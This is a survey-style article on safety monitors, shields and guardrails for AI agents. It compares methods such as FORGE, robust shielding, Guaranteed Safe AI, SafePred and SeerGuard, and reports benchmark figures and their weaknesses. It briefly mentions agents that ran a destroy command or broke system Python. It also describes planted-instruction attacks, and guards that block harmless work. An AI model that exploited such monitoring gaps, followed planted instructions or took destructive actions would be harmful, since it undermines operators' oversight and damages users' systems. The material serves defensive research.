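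| Domain | GPT-5.4 mini alone | With MENTOR | Claude Haiku 4.5 alone | With MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 62 | 77 | 64 | 72 |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 49 | 63 | 58 | 72 |
| Retail | 21 | 40 | 23 | 26 |
| Airline | 34 | 61 | 55 | 64 |

Each domain has only 43 to 57 tasks, so the smallest gains may be due to chance. Results on AgentOrca, a benchmark from other researchers, give stronger evidence. On its banking tasks, MENTOR raised Qwen3's score from 37 to 80 per cent and the stronger Qwen3.6's from 82 to 90 per cent.

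Part of the shield's benefit is consistency. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 67 per cent of airline attempts both with and without the shield, but with it, the successes were more often on the same tasks. The shield may also do some harm. In the Sneaky Sasquatch domain, GPT-5.4 mini completed 95 per cent of tasks at least once in five attempts without the shield and 86 per cent with it. With only 43 tasks, the difference could be chance, but a wrong rule would have the same effect because it would block the right action on every attempt.

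### From prose to rules

MENTOR tests rules in a loop because models write valid rules much more reliably than correct ones. *ActPlane* (2026) describes a system that enforces rules at the operating-system level. An agent running on GPT-5.5 translated all 607 written policies into rules that compiled, at under three cents per policy. Only two needed a second attempt, but a rule that compiles can still misstate the policy.

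Suppose a car's policy is to close every window that is more than 20 per cent open when the air conditioning comes on. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) turns this policy into a rule that reads each window's position and issues a command to close any that is above 20 per cent. With windows at 25, 100, 0 and 10 per cent, the rule closes the first two. A rule that tested for 20 per cent or more would also be well formed and give the same result here, but it would wrongly close a window at exactly 20 per cent.

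*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that over 90 per cent of the temporal-logic formulas that language models write are well formed, but it found no study of open-ended tasks in which fewer than 10 per cent had the wrong meaning. Asking the user about ambiguous phrases and breaking long requirements into parts both reduce these errors but do not eliminate them. A program will not notice, as a person might, that a badly worded policy makes no sense in some situation. *NOMOS* (2026) warns that enforcement without judgement executes a rule's defects "exactly as written".

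### Rules over an agent's history

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a system that records what an agent has read and done, then checks each new action against that record. Its rules use Datalog, a language for deriving facts from other facts. One rule blocks an email to an outside address if the email may depend on both an untrusted document and a secret file. FORGE traces this dependence through every message in between, so the rule still applies if the agent first copies the secret into a summary.

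People can write the rules or have a language model translate them from prose. Palumbo and colleagues don't guarantee that the translation is correct, since it might omit a clause or add one that nobody wrote. They recommend checking that every requirement has a rule and that every rule comes from a requirement. They do guarantee enforcement, provided that every relevant action passes through the monitor and the recorded facts are accurate. The monitor doesn't check an action that reaches the network by another route, just as pip's check misses a redirected python3 link.

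Tests of FORGE used simulated customer service tasks with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All the agents already had the company's policy in their prompts, so the rules added no new information. With FORGE, average success still rose from 74.7 to 81.5 per cent on airline tasks and from 86.3 to 87.4 per cent on retail tasks. GPT-5.2 gained 14.5 points on the airline tasks, while Gemini lost 1.5. Most of the airline gain came from the 33 of 150 combinations of task and model in which FORGE blocked an action. Success on those rose by 31.1 points, so the agents usually recovered after a refusal.

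The loss of useful work was larger in tests with planted instructions, where an attacker hides commands in the text that an agent reads. FORGE's rules cut successful attacks to 0.9 per cent, from 14.1 per cent with a defence that only repeated the user's request. But the rules also stopped ordinary work. When there was no attack, the share of tasks that the agent completed fell from 83.7 to 62.5 per cent.

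### Rules that forecast nothing

The drone's shield predicts where the drone could end up, but many rules for software agents make no such prediction. One of FORGE's airline rules blocks a booking that includes luggage if the customer never asked for any. Another deployment blocks an agent from publishing code until security scans have covered the latest edits. These rules check only an action's form or what came before it, so the scan rule can't detect whether the new code will crash the server.

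MENTOR checks further ahead than these methods, but only against the rules in the manual. It determines whether the agent can still complete the task within those rules, and doesn't model how the booking would affect the traveller's week.

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) checked recorded agent runs against five general rules, each of which required some earlier approval or consent before a risky type of action, such as deleting something or sending money. The rules flagged 70.1 per cent of successful attacks, but also 29.3 per cent of harmless runs. Because the benchmark's recordings contained no approvals, the rules could only flag actions by type, and a list of keywords would have produced the same results. On banking tasks, where moving money is normal, the rules flagged 79.2 per cent of harmless runs.

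Such rules can still prevent harm that nobody has modelled. A rule that an agent needs approval before it changes system software would have stopped the Python command, even though it doesn't mention package managers. But the person asked for approval can still allow the command, as Grigorev did with his agent's destroy command.

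## Safety guarantees when the model of the world may be wrong

Suppose an agent has run a command 1,000 times without causing harm. If the runs are independent and each has the same chance of harm, p, the chance of no harm in 1,000 runs is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. This equals 5 per cent when p is about 0.3 per cent, so that is the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on p. For n runs without harm, the bound is roughly 3/n. If p is 0.3 per cent, the chance of harm at least once in another 100 runs is 26 per cent.

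The calculation also assumes that conditions stay the same. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver stepping in. If people later get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them, the test no longer shows how safe the car is. A model of the environment can allow for changes like this, but someone has to estimate its probabilities, and the estimates may be wrong.

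### Shields computed from samples

A designer who doesn't know how often the wind blows a drone off course can fly it from the same cell 20 times and count the gusts. If gusts occur on 5 per cent of flights, more than a third of such 20-flight tests will include none. A shield that used a count of zero as its estimate would treat gusts as impossible.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, from June 2026, uses a range of probabilities instead. With no gusts in 20 flights, the 95 per cent range runs from 0 to about 17 per cent. A program computes such a range for every transition and then assumes the worst probabilities that the ranges allow. Let β(s) be the smallest achievable risk, under that assumption, of ever reaching an unsafe state from state s. It is 1 if s is unsafe. Otherwise

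β(s) = minₐ max_P Σ P(s′) · β(s′),

where P stands for any set of next-state probabilities that fits the ranges for action a in state s. This is the ordinary probabilistic shield's formula without the limit on the number of steps and with one addition, the maximum, which picks the worst such set.

The shield also keeps a budget, the maximum probability of a violation that the agent is still allowed. Before each action, the agent assigns a budget v(s′) to every possible next state. Each budget must be at least β(s′), so an unsafe state always gets a budget of 1. The shield allows the action only if the worst-case average of these budgets is no higher than the current budget.

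This prevents an agent from repeatedly taking an acceptable risk, as it could in Heck and colleagues' example with three stages and a limit of 20 per cent. The first risky action fails 10 per cent of the time. If the agent survives, its remaining risk budget v must satisfy 0.1 × 1 + 0.9v ≤ 0.2, so v is at most 11 per cent. A second risky action would need 19 per cent, so the shield blocks it.

Heck and colleagues' own solution fixed in advance where the agent may take risks. Here the agent decides this itself by dividing its budget among the possible next states before it acts.

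If every true transition probability lies within its estimated range, the chance of a violation stays below the chosen limit, whichever of the shield's permitted actions the agent takes. But the ranges are estimated from samples, so any of them could be wrong. If each range has a chance τ of being wrong and there are ψ transitions, the confidence that all the ranges are correct is at least 1 − ψτ. For 95 per cent confidence over 1,000 transitions, each range must hold with 99.995 per cent confidence, which makes the ranges wide. That still leaves a chance of up to 5 per cent that the safety limit does not apply.

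The experiments used two versions each of three simulated tasks, including a Pacman game, with between 10 and 20,000 samples of each action in each state. Shields based on single estimates often earned high rewards but frequently missed the required level of safety when the number of samples was small or moderate. The robust shields met that level whenever the program could build one, but with too few samples the ranges were sometimes so wide that no shield could satisfy the limit. With more samples, the robust shields' rewards approached those of a shield that had the true probabilities. Each safety figure comes from only three random seeds with 15 test runs per seed, so the proof is much stronger evidence of safety than the experiments.

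### Learning the probabilities during the task

The robust shield's samples came from a simulator because sampling every action in every state means trying dangerous actions too. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026), Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues instead let the agent collect samples while it learns its task. By default, their method recomputes the ranges and the shield every 1,000 attempts at the task. If no action is safe enough, the shield allows the safest one and any that are nearly as safe.

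In one test, the agent chose between two roads, each 100 steps long. An unshielded agent learned to take the more rewarding road, and 40.1 per cent of its runs were unsafe. The adaptive shield kept the agent on the other road, with no unsafe runs. In another test, the agent had to visit checkpoints near a gravity well. Without a shield, 99.2 per cent of runs were unsafe, compared with 3.9 per cent under the adaptive shield. A shield given the true probabilities had a similar rate, 4.5 per cent, but its agent earned an average reward of 19.86, compared with 8.27 under the adaptive shield. Most of that difference arose because the adaptive shield was not given the true probabilities.

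A cautious shield can also prevent the agent from learning that an action is safe. The range for an untried action is wide, so the shield blocks the action, and the range stays wide. Brorholt and colleagues let the agent ignore the shield and act at random on 5 per cent of its steps during training. This helped the agent find better routes in two of the five environments, but the random actions remove any guarantee during training, when real damage could occur. In a test based on aircraft avoiding a collision, the shield also kept the agent on the first tolerable route it found, because less explored routes looked riskier, even though some may have been safer.

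The result also depends on how many steps ahead the shield checks. With any horizon up to 75 steps, the agent in the road test still took the dangerous road, and 40.1 per cent of its runs were unsafe. With a horizon of 100 steps or more, no runs were unsafe.

Both methods assume that the designer has listed the states that matter for safety, that the agent can tell which one it is in, and that the probabilities stay fixed. Brorholt and colleagues also assume that the designer knows every possible transition, but not its probability. The robust shield can learn which transitions exist, but samples cannot prove that a transition is impossible, so the designer has to assume a minimum probability for any that exist. With a minimum of 1 per cent, it takes about 370 identical outcomes to rule out a different one with 95 per cent confidence. That minimum also excludes, by assumption rather than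 evidence, a failure that happens once in 10,000 times. A range of probabilities also cannot cover an outcome that the model has no state for.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a general framework for safety guarantees, meant to extend to AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. They argue that testing alone isn't enough because testers can miss serious failures and powerful AI will create new situations. Their framework has three parts: a world model, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof or a bound on the chance of violating the specification.

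One of their examples is a machine that makes DNA to order. The world model relates molecular structures to disease, the specification rejects sequences that people could use to make pathogens or toxins, and the system must verify that each sequence's risk stays below a cautious limit. A shield also has a world model, a specification and a verification step, but on a smaller scale.

The verifier can be a small program even when the AI system is huge and nobody understands it, because a few hundred lines of code can check a proof that may be very hard to find. Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 to 10 and count only the top three grades as strong: tests that cover a known share of possible cases in finite time, a sound bound on the chance of failure, and a proof short enough for people to read and check.

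All of these guarantees depend on the world model, so Dalrymple and colleagues also grade world models by how much safety each would provide if it could be built.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | No explicit model; the assumptions are implicit in the training data and the AI system |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings people cannot inspect |
| 2 | A learned distribution over causal models, tested by whether it gives enough weight to models that people have proposed, for example in scientific papers |
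| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| 5 | No model, because the specification must hold in every possible world |

The important change from level 1 to level 3 is that people can examine the model's uncertainty. In a new situation, a black-box simulator can assign high confidence to a wrong prediction, whereas a distribution over causal models can show that several explanations fit the data but predict different effects for an action. One system can mix levels, with a rigorous model of its own sensors and a weaker one of the people around it.

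Even a small chance of error in the model can greatly weaken a safety guarantee over many steps. Suppose the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, and a verifier has proved that the agent is safe for n steps if the model is right. Then the agent is safe in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.1 per cent, this lower bound is about 90 per cent for 100 steps and 37 per cent for 1,000.

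### A bound across several theories

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to bound the risk of an action when it isn't clear which model of the world is right. The method keeps many theories of the world and updates the probability of each as data arrive. It multiplies each theory's probability by the chance of harm that theory predicts from the action, then selects the theory with the highest product. This theory is both plausible and pessimistic, and its predicted chance of harm is used as the bound.

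For example, suppose there are two theories about how often changing the system's Python does harm on a certain type of machine. The mild theory puts it at 1 per cent of the time, and the severe theory at 60 per cent. At first the two theories are equally probable. Two trials on disposable copies then do no harm. The chance of that is 0.99², or about 0.98, on the mild theory and 0.4², or 0.16, on the severe one, so the severe theory's probability falls from 50 to about 14 per cent.

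Averaging the two theories gives a 9 per cent chance of harm, so a check with a limit of 10 per cent would pass the action. The cautious method instead multiplies each theory's probability by its chance of harm, which gives 0.86 × 0.01 = 0.0086 for the mild theory and 0.14 × 0.6 = 0.084 for the severe one. The severe theory has the higher product, so its 60 per cent chance of harm becomes the bound and the check blocks the action. After five harmless trials, the severe theory's probability is only 1.1 per cent, the mild theory has the higher product, and the bound drops to 1 per cent.

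Without any theories, five harmless trials would give an upper bound of 45 per cent. The much lower figure comes from assuming that one of the two theories is true. Suppose instead that the true chance of harm is 10 per cent, and that 10 of the next 100 trials do harm. That is far more than the mild theory predicts, but the severe theory's prediction is even further off. The mild theory's probability therefore approaches 100 per cent, and the bound stays at 1 per cent, a tenth of the true value. Bengio and colleagues point out that when none of the theories is true, the probabilities concentrate on whichever theories are closest to the truth. The closest theory may still badly underestimate the harm, and more data won't correct it.

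Under the first theorem, the bound eventually holds for independent data if the true theory is on the list and starts with a nonzero probability. The proof does not give the number of observations needed. A second theorem covers data that depend on earlier events, and its bound holds at every moment with a probability of at least 1 − δ. This bound comes from the most pessimistic theory among those with at least a share α of the combined probability of themselves and all likelier theories. But α must be below δ times the true theory's initial probability. With a million theories that start out equally likely and δ at 5 per cent, α must be below one in 20 million, so a single far-fetched theory could remain under consideration and block an action for a long time.

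The paper's experiment shows the same tension. An agent chose repeatedly among ten options, and the game ended in an explosion if a reward exceeded a certain level. The check considered up to 1,024 theories of how the rewards worked, one of which was always true. It blocked almost everything when α was close to 0. With α close to 1, explosions were frequent, and the check usually underestimated the risk of dangerous options. At values in between, it performed much like simply averaging the theories. The method therefore had no clear advantage at practical settings, even under the favourable condition that the true theory was included.

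### Can anyone build an adequate model?

A wind-blown grid is easy to model, but an agent that deals with people, markets or ecosystems may affect them in ways that nobody can write down. Dalrymple and colleagues raise this objection to their own proposal, saying that the world may be so complex that a sufficiently accurate model is impossible even in principle, for instance because its dynamics are chaotic. They also doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both accurate and open to inspection, and note that such a model would amount to a general AI. They add that even a perfect model of physics would not show whether a molecule is poisonous, since that depends on facts about human cells. A specification must also define harm, and people disagree about where harm begins.

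The problem already affects ordinary software. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Even correct proofs about the software could fail to prevent this, because they did not cover how the hardware behaved.

One of their replies is to make the model conservative. It can list a set of things a person might do, rather than predict which one they will do, and the agent must then be safe for all of them. This works when the set is small enough that the agent can still do its job. Koenighofer and colleagues' drone could deliver parcels while its shield treated another drone as hostile. But an assistant that had to be safe whatever its users did with its advice could give almost no advice.

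Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI systems can carry out the complicated plans that would make them a serious danger, accurate models of the world must be possible. But an agent needs to predict only what matters for its own plan, while a safety check needs to predict everything that could do harm. The Python agent, for example, could forecast that its project would run. And even if a network can predict something, people may not be able to extract the prediction in a form they can audit.

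Their most general reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a model makes those assumptions explicit. This is a good reason to write a model, because regulators and other outsiders can then challenge it. But stating the assumptions doesn't make them true, and a precise figure for the risk may give people more confidence in the model than it deserves.

The case for narrow uses is much stronger. A world model for translating a program from one language to another has to cover only the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, and AI hardware that works only in a certain place or for a limited time. Each could be useful even if no one ever models a whole society.

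AI systems could also write much of the model, as programs that experts then inspect. This would make larger models practical to build, but Dalrymple and colleagues expect accuracy to be one of the main difficulties. Experts inspecting a long program would also find it harder to spot what is missing than what is false. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest comparing the model's predictions with what happens and handing control to a simple backup system when the two diverge. This helps if the divergence appears before the damage occurs.

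### ARIA's change of course

The largest publicly funded test of these ideas has moved towards narrow uses. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched Safeguarded AI in 2024 under Dalrymple to show that powerful AI could do valuable work while a "gatekeeper" checked its outputs against mathematical guarantees. In April 2025, the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) described nine teams working on quantitative guarantees for safety-critical uses.

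In November 2025, ARIA dropped its plan to fund a team to develop specialised AI for the programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he had come to expect many of the necessary abilities to appear in general models anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to tools for writing and checking models and proofs. It later cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems, but the existing projects will run to their scheduled end. One existing project is building mathematical models of pharmaceutical supply chains, after interviews with more than 80 people in the industry.

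In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann writes that the programme changed direction because AI had advanced faster than expected and international agreement on using gatekeepers had become less likely. Ammann has replaced Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple is now an adviser. The programme's first priority is cybersecurity, where a program's own code supplies much of the model that a proof needs.

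ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a £59 million programme that is putting £22 million into eight projects to test whether AI can help prove the security of software and hardware in real use. The projects' targets include code that runs on millions of Android devices and systems for containing AI agents. A further call, listed in Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, offered £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team, with proposals due by 31 October 2026.

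The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027. Its longer-term aims still include energy grids, medical devices and other physical systems, but it now works mainly on proving properties of software. It may therefore end without having tested a gatekeeper on an agent that acts in open-ended settings. Ammann also expects that as proofs become easier to produce, more of the work will fall to people, who will have to audit the specifications and assumptions on which the proofs depend.

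## Running actions in simulators and learned world models first

A shield needs a list of states and the probabilities of moving between them, which nobody has written for an ordinary computer. But people can copy a computer, run the agent's command on the copy and look at the result.

This is one of three different methods that people call simulation. Engineers also compute what a physical system will do from a model of it, and some researchers use a neural network to predict what will happen.

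| | Where the knowledge comes from | Who can inspect it | How it tends to err |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of a software system | The software itself | Anyone who can run or read the software | The copy lacks something important, or the original has changed since |
| Engineered physical model | Physics, measurements and test runs | Engineers with access to the equations and data | A measurement is wrong, or conditions differ from those the engineers planned for |
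| Learned world model | Training data | Nobody in detail, although people can test its predictions | It makes a plausible prediction that is false |

### Trying a command in a copy

A test in a copy of the Python agent's machine could show that the package manager no longer starts, even if the test's author did not know why. The main advantage of a copy over a knowledge graph or a set of rules is that it includes dependencies nobody has recorded.

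*Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026), a survey, notes that trial and error in the real environment is slow and expensive, and that an agent may be unable to undo a mistaken deletion or message. Testing actions in a copy of the environment avoids such permanent mistakes only if the copy is a sandbox, cut off from everything outside it. A copied email program with a working connection sends real emails. Developers can replace the outside services with imitations, but an imitation is a hand-written model and can be wrong, like any other model.

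Some systems are also hard to copy. Grigorev's agent would have needed a copy of everything in production, including the database and network, to rehearse the destroy command in full. A one-minute test could miss harm that takes time to appear. For example, a service that relies on the old Python version may keep running until its next restart.

A digital twin serves as the copy for physical equipment. It is an engineered model of one machine or network, and sensors keep it up to date. It includes only what its engineers chose to model, so it cannot reveal a connection they did not know about.

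### When agents decide whether to simulate

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, gave agents an error-free simulator, a clone of the environment in its current state. At each step, the agent could act for real or try an action in the clone first. The tasks were crossing a frozen lake without falling in, finding a place in a house, moving objects with a robot arm, and solving the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The table gives average results over all four tasks.

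| Model | Success without the clone (%) | Success with the clone (%) | Tasks in which the agent used the clone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 22 | 27 |
| GPT-4o | 40 | 36 | 18 |
| GPT-5-mini | 41 | 43 | 61 |
| GPT-5 | 47 | 48 | 21 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 35 | 27 | 100 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 42 | 38 | 66 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20 | 20 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40 | 34 | 53 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37 | 33 | 22 |

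Six of the nine models did worse with the clone available. GPT-5's success rate rose from 77 to 89 per cent on the frozen lake and from 6 to 14 per cent on Sokoban, but fell three points on navigation. When Qian and colleagues made agents simulate before every action, average success fell on all four tasks.

Agents often got stuck in loops, made new plans without carrying them out, or misread what the clone showed them. Many used the clone only to confirm a single guess instead of comparing several options. Recording simulated and real outcomes in the same history may have added to the confusion, because the agent had to keep track of which moves it had really made. Runs with more simulations succeeded less often, but simulating may not have caused the failures, since a struggling agent has more reason to simulate.

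These results agree with those of Nguyen and colleagues, whose desktop agents gained little from true screenshots of the future once they had a tutorial. The results are less informative about outside checks. A check can run every risky command in the copy whether or not the agent asks, and a program can compare the result with a fixed requirement, such as that the package manager starts. The agent then doesn't have to interpret a screenshot or decide when to simulate. Qian and colleagues did not test this, but fighter aircraft have used something like it for years.

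### Auto GCAS, a check on human pilots

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of a fighter aircraft that is about to hit the ground. The US Air Force Research Laboratory developed it with Lockheed Martin and NASA to check human pilots, not AI systems. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to crashes of this kind. The aircraft usually works, but the pilot is distracted, disoriented or unconscious and may not respond to a warning.

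In *Point of Recovery*, an article for the Air Force's *Airman* magazine, Shapiro describes how the system works. It takes the aircraft's position from GPS, predicts its path and compares the path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is likely, it warns the pilot. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls into a climb at five times the force of gravity and hands back control.

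The most important path to predict is the escape path. The FAA VAIL Project, which is building open-source versions of the system, points out that the predicted pull-up differs from a simple extension of the aircraft's current course. If the monitor can predict how much room a pull-up needs, it can wait until that room has almost run out, without having to infer what the pilot intends. To make this prediction possible, engineers have the autopilot fly the escape many times, in simulation or in test flights, and fit a model to the results. They then have to verify the model, since the whole system depends on it.

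A fighter has enough thrust to escape with a single manoeuvre. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System* explains that slower aircraft climb less well but can turn tightly, so their version of the system chooses among at least three escapes: a climb straight ahead, to the left or to the right.

The designers required Auto GCAS, in order of priority, to do no harm, to avoid interfering with the pilot, and to prevent collisions. If the system cannot confirm which way up the aircraft is, it switches itself off, because a pull-up based on a faulty sensor could fly a safe aircraft into the ground. Avoiding interference ranks above preventing collisions because fighter pilots fly low on purpose and will turn the system off if it constantly gives false alarms. The designers therefore accepted that it would fail to prevent some collisions so that pilots would trust it.

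Shapiro describes a student pilot who fainted during a turn at more than eight times the force of gravity. His F-16 fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet within seconds, while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The aircraft then rolled upright and climbed by itself.

Before the Air Force adopted the system, testers recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure. If those were independent trials under realistic conditions, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate would be about 0.18 per cent. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives the totals as 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The F-35 has had the system since 2019, and Aviation Week reports that the US Navy will begin fitting it to two more aircraft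 types.

This is good evidence that a model outside the pilot's control can prevent disasters, but the problem suits the method unusually well. The terrain doesn't move, everyone agrees that the aircraft shouldn't hit it, and pulling up is nearly always safe. The terrain map doesn't include other aircraft, so AFRL had to develop a separate system to prevent collisions in the air. Most software agents have no standard escape comparable to pulling up. Many checks refuse the action instead, which may do harm if the agent is halfway through a task.

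### Learning when it is too late to recover

In *From Refusal to Recovery*, a paper for the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, Pandya, Bland and colleagues built a guardrail that learns both when to step in and what to do instead. They point out that an agent steering a car towards an obstacle can cause a crash by refusing to act.

Their guardrail, ReGuard, relies on a margin ℓ that measures the distance from failure. For a car, ℓ is the distance to the nearest obstacle or the edge of the road. For a shopping agent, it is the budget minus the total in the basket. The value of a situation z is

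V(z) = max_π min_t ℓ(s_t),

where π is a way of choosing actions and s_t is the state of the world at time t. For each way of acting, the formula takes the smallest margin that ever occurs, and then it picks the way of acting that makes this smallest margin as large as possible. If V is negative, failure is unavoidable even with the best possible actions. ReGuard estimates the same quantity for each proposed action. If the estimate is positive, the action goes ahead. If not, ReGuard substitutes the action with the highest estimate.

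The drone's shield applied the same idea, but its program had a complete list of states and could prove its answer. ReGuard is a billion-parameter language model that reads a text description of the situation and has learned from simulated outcomes, so its estimates are not proven.

One shopping task shows why the guardrail has to consider more than the next step. The basket holds seven items worth $469.89, the budget is $50, and the agent can remove only five items before checkout. Every removal lowers the total, so none looks like a mistake. An agent built on Llama 3.1 used some of its removals on cheap items and reached checkout with $118.98 in the basket, while ReGuard reached it with $40.94. ReGuard stayed within budget for seven of eight starting baskets, as did GPT-4o without special training. The small Llama models did so for four or five.

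In the larger driving test, when ReGuard chose every action, the car reached its goal safely in 77.3 per cent of runs and failed in 18.8 per cent. A guardrail given the exact positions of everything on the road succeeded in 85.2 per cent of runs, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning succeeded in 39.5 per cent. Pandya and colleagues also trained a monitor to predict only whether the next action would cause a crash. Its warnings came too late, and pairing it with a good recovery driver did not help much.

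ReGuard hardly ever flagged an action from which the best driver could have recovered. Its serious weakness as a detector is that it flagged only 56 per cent of the actions from which its own recovery would fail, because it overestimated its ability to recover. Auto GCAS avoids this kind of error by modelling one well-tested escape manoeuvre.

Training also requires a simulator that reliably reports harmful outcomes, and many kinds of agent don't have one. Each guardrail covers one fixed definition of failure. People can inspect the simulator and the margin, but what the network has learned from them is as hard to interpret as any other model's weights.

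### SafePred's written policies and predicted consequences

SafePred, the system for which Chen and colleagues described the Python case, uses a language model instead of a simulator to predict what an action will lead to.

Before the agent starts, a language model extracts rules from safety documents, merges duplicates and gives each rule an identifier and a risk level. Chen and colleagues add a general rule that actions must serve the user's goal. Each time the agent proposes an action, the predicting model receives the rules, the user's goal, the agent's plan, a description of the screen and up to seven recent steps.

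This model does three things in response to a single prompt. First, it predicts what the action will change on the screen and how it will affect the task later on, for example by creating an obstacle or doing something irreversible. It predicts these longer-term effects without working through each later screen. It then lists any policies the action would violate and explains why. If it finds violations, it also writes advice for the agent.

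A formula turns the violations into a risk score. If the score is at or below a threshold, the action runs. Otherwise the agent receives the advice, revises its plan and proposes another action, up to a maximum number of attempts.

In one run, the user wanted nine lines of code indented, and the screen contained a planted instruction to stop work. The agent recognised the instruction as malicious but later proposed to give up. SafePred's model predicted that giving up would leave the screen unchanged and the task unfinished. Its output cited two policies, one on serving the user's goal and one on planted instructions, and recommended that the agent select the lines and press Tab.

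The policies are the only stored information in this system that people can read and correct. The same model produces both the forecast and the verdict in one reply, so a gap in its knowledge affects both. A policy against damaging system software would not stop the Python change if the model failed to foresee the damage.

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on OS-Harm, a set of tasks in desktop programs, and on WASP, in which attackers plant instructions on websites. The agent ran on GPT-4o, and Qwen3-Max made the predictions. HarmonyGuard, the main system it was compared with, also used Qwen3-Max but judged each action without predicting its consequences. The table shows the percentage of tasks in which the agent followed the policies and the percentage it completed.

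| Guard | OS-Harm: followed policies | OS-Harm: completed | WASP: followed policies | WASP: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0 | 22.0 | 54.8 | 63.1 |
| Policies in the agent's own prompt | 92.0 | 17.0 | 89.3 | 61.9 |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0 | 24.0 | 92.9 | 76.2 |
| SafePred | 99.0 | 35.0 | 97.6 | 97.6 |

SafePred did best on every measure, but it used almost twice as many tokens as the unguarded agent and had three times the delay. Chen and colleagues also took the policies from the papers that introduced the two benchmarks, so the policies matched the tests unusually well.

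Prediction may also explain less of the gain than the name SafePred suggests. When several guards labelled steps from WASP as safe or unsafe, SafePred was right 90.6 per cent of the time and HarmonyGuard 89.5 per cent. That 1.1-point difference could hardly explain a 21-point gap in completed tasks, and much of the gap probably came from the advice to the agent.

### Little room to measure long-term harm

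Chen and colleagues classed 44 of the 100 OS-Harm tasks as involving long-term risk, such as sending out API keys or setting unsafe permissions on a script. They removed parts of SafePred to see which mattered on these tasks. The results below are converted from percentages to numbers of tasks.

| Version | Followed policies (of 44) | Completed (of 44) |
|---|---|---|
| Full SafePred | 44 | 11 |
| Without revising the plan | 41 | 9 |
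| Without advice on the risk | 44 | 7 |
| Without short-term prediction | 42 | 8 |
| Without long-term prediction | 41 | 10 |
| No guard | 41 | 10 |

The paper gives the full system's completion rate on long-term tasks as 35 per cent, but that is its rate on all 100 tasks. Subtracting the short-term tasks it completed, which the paper reports separately, leaves 11 completed long-term tasks, or 25 per cent. Each part of the system therefore helps less than the published comparison implies.

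Without long-term prediction, SafePred did no better here than no guard, which fits the theory behind it. But the unguarded agent already followed the policies in 41 of the 44 tasks, so the evidence for predicting long-term harm comes from three tasks. The benchmark also ends before any delayed harm could occur, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks don't represent such harm well. A language model judged whether the agent had followed the policies.

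The results depended heavily on the quality of the predicting model. Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter version on about 1,500 predictions by larger models. With this version, the agent followed the policies in 94 per cent of OS-Harm tasks but completed only 23 per cent, one point more than with no guard, even though the training examples came from the same benchmark.

### SeerGuard on phones

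In *SeerGuard*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a model of similar size to check agents that operate phones. The model first rejects openly malicious user requests. Then, before each tap or entry, it reads the screenshot, describes in words what the action will lead to, and labels the action safe or unsafe. An unsafe label ends the task. Unlike SafePred, SeerGuard does not help the agent find another way.

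Few recordings of dangerous phone use exist, so Yu and colleagues combined general examples of safe and unsafe requests, ordinary phone recordings with safety labels added, a small collection of risky operations, and invented examples for 100 popular apps. The full training set had 148,000 items.

They tested SeerGuard on 150 high-risk and 100 low-risk tasks. Their main results are weighted scores, which correspond to these percentages:

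| Agent's model | High-risk tasks completed: alone → guarded | Low-risk tasks completed: alone → guarded | Low-risk tasks refused: alone → guarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46 → 16 | 93 → 69 | 0 → 26 |
| GPT-5.1 | 37 → 13 | 92 → 65 | 1 → 22 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 43 → 13 | 42 → 34 | 0 → 17 |

SeerGuard prevented about two thirds of the harmful completions, but it also kept the two stronger agents from completing about a quarter of the harmless tasks. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often dangerous tasks come up. If they are rare, most of the refusals will be false alarms.

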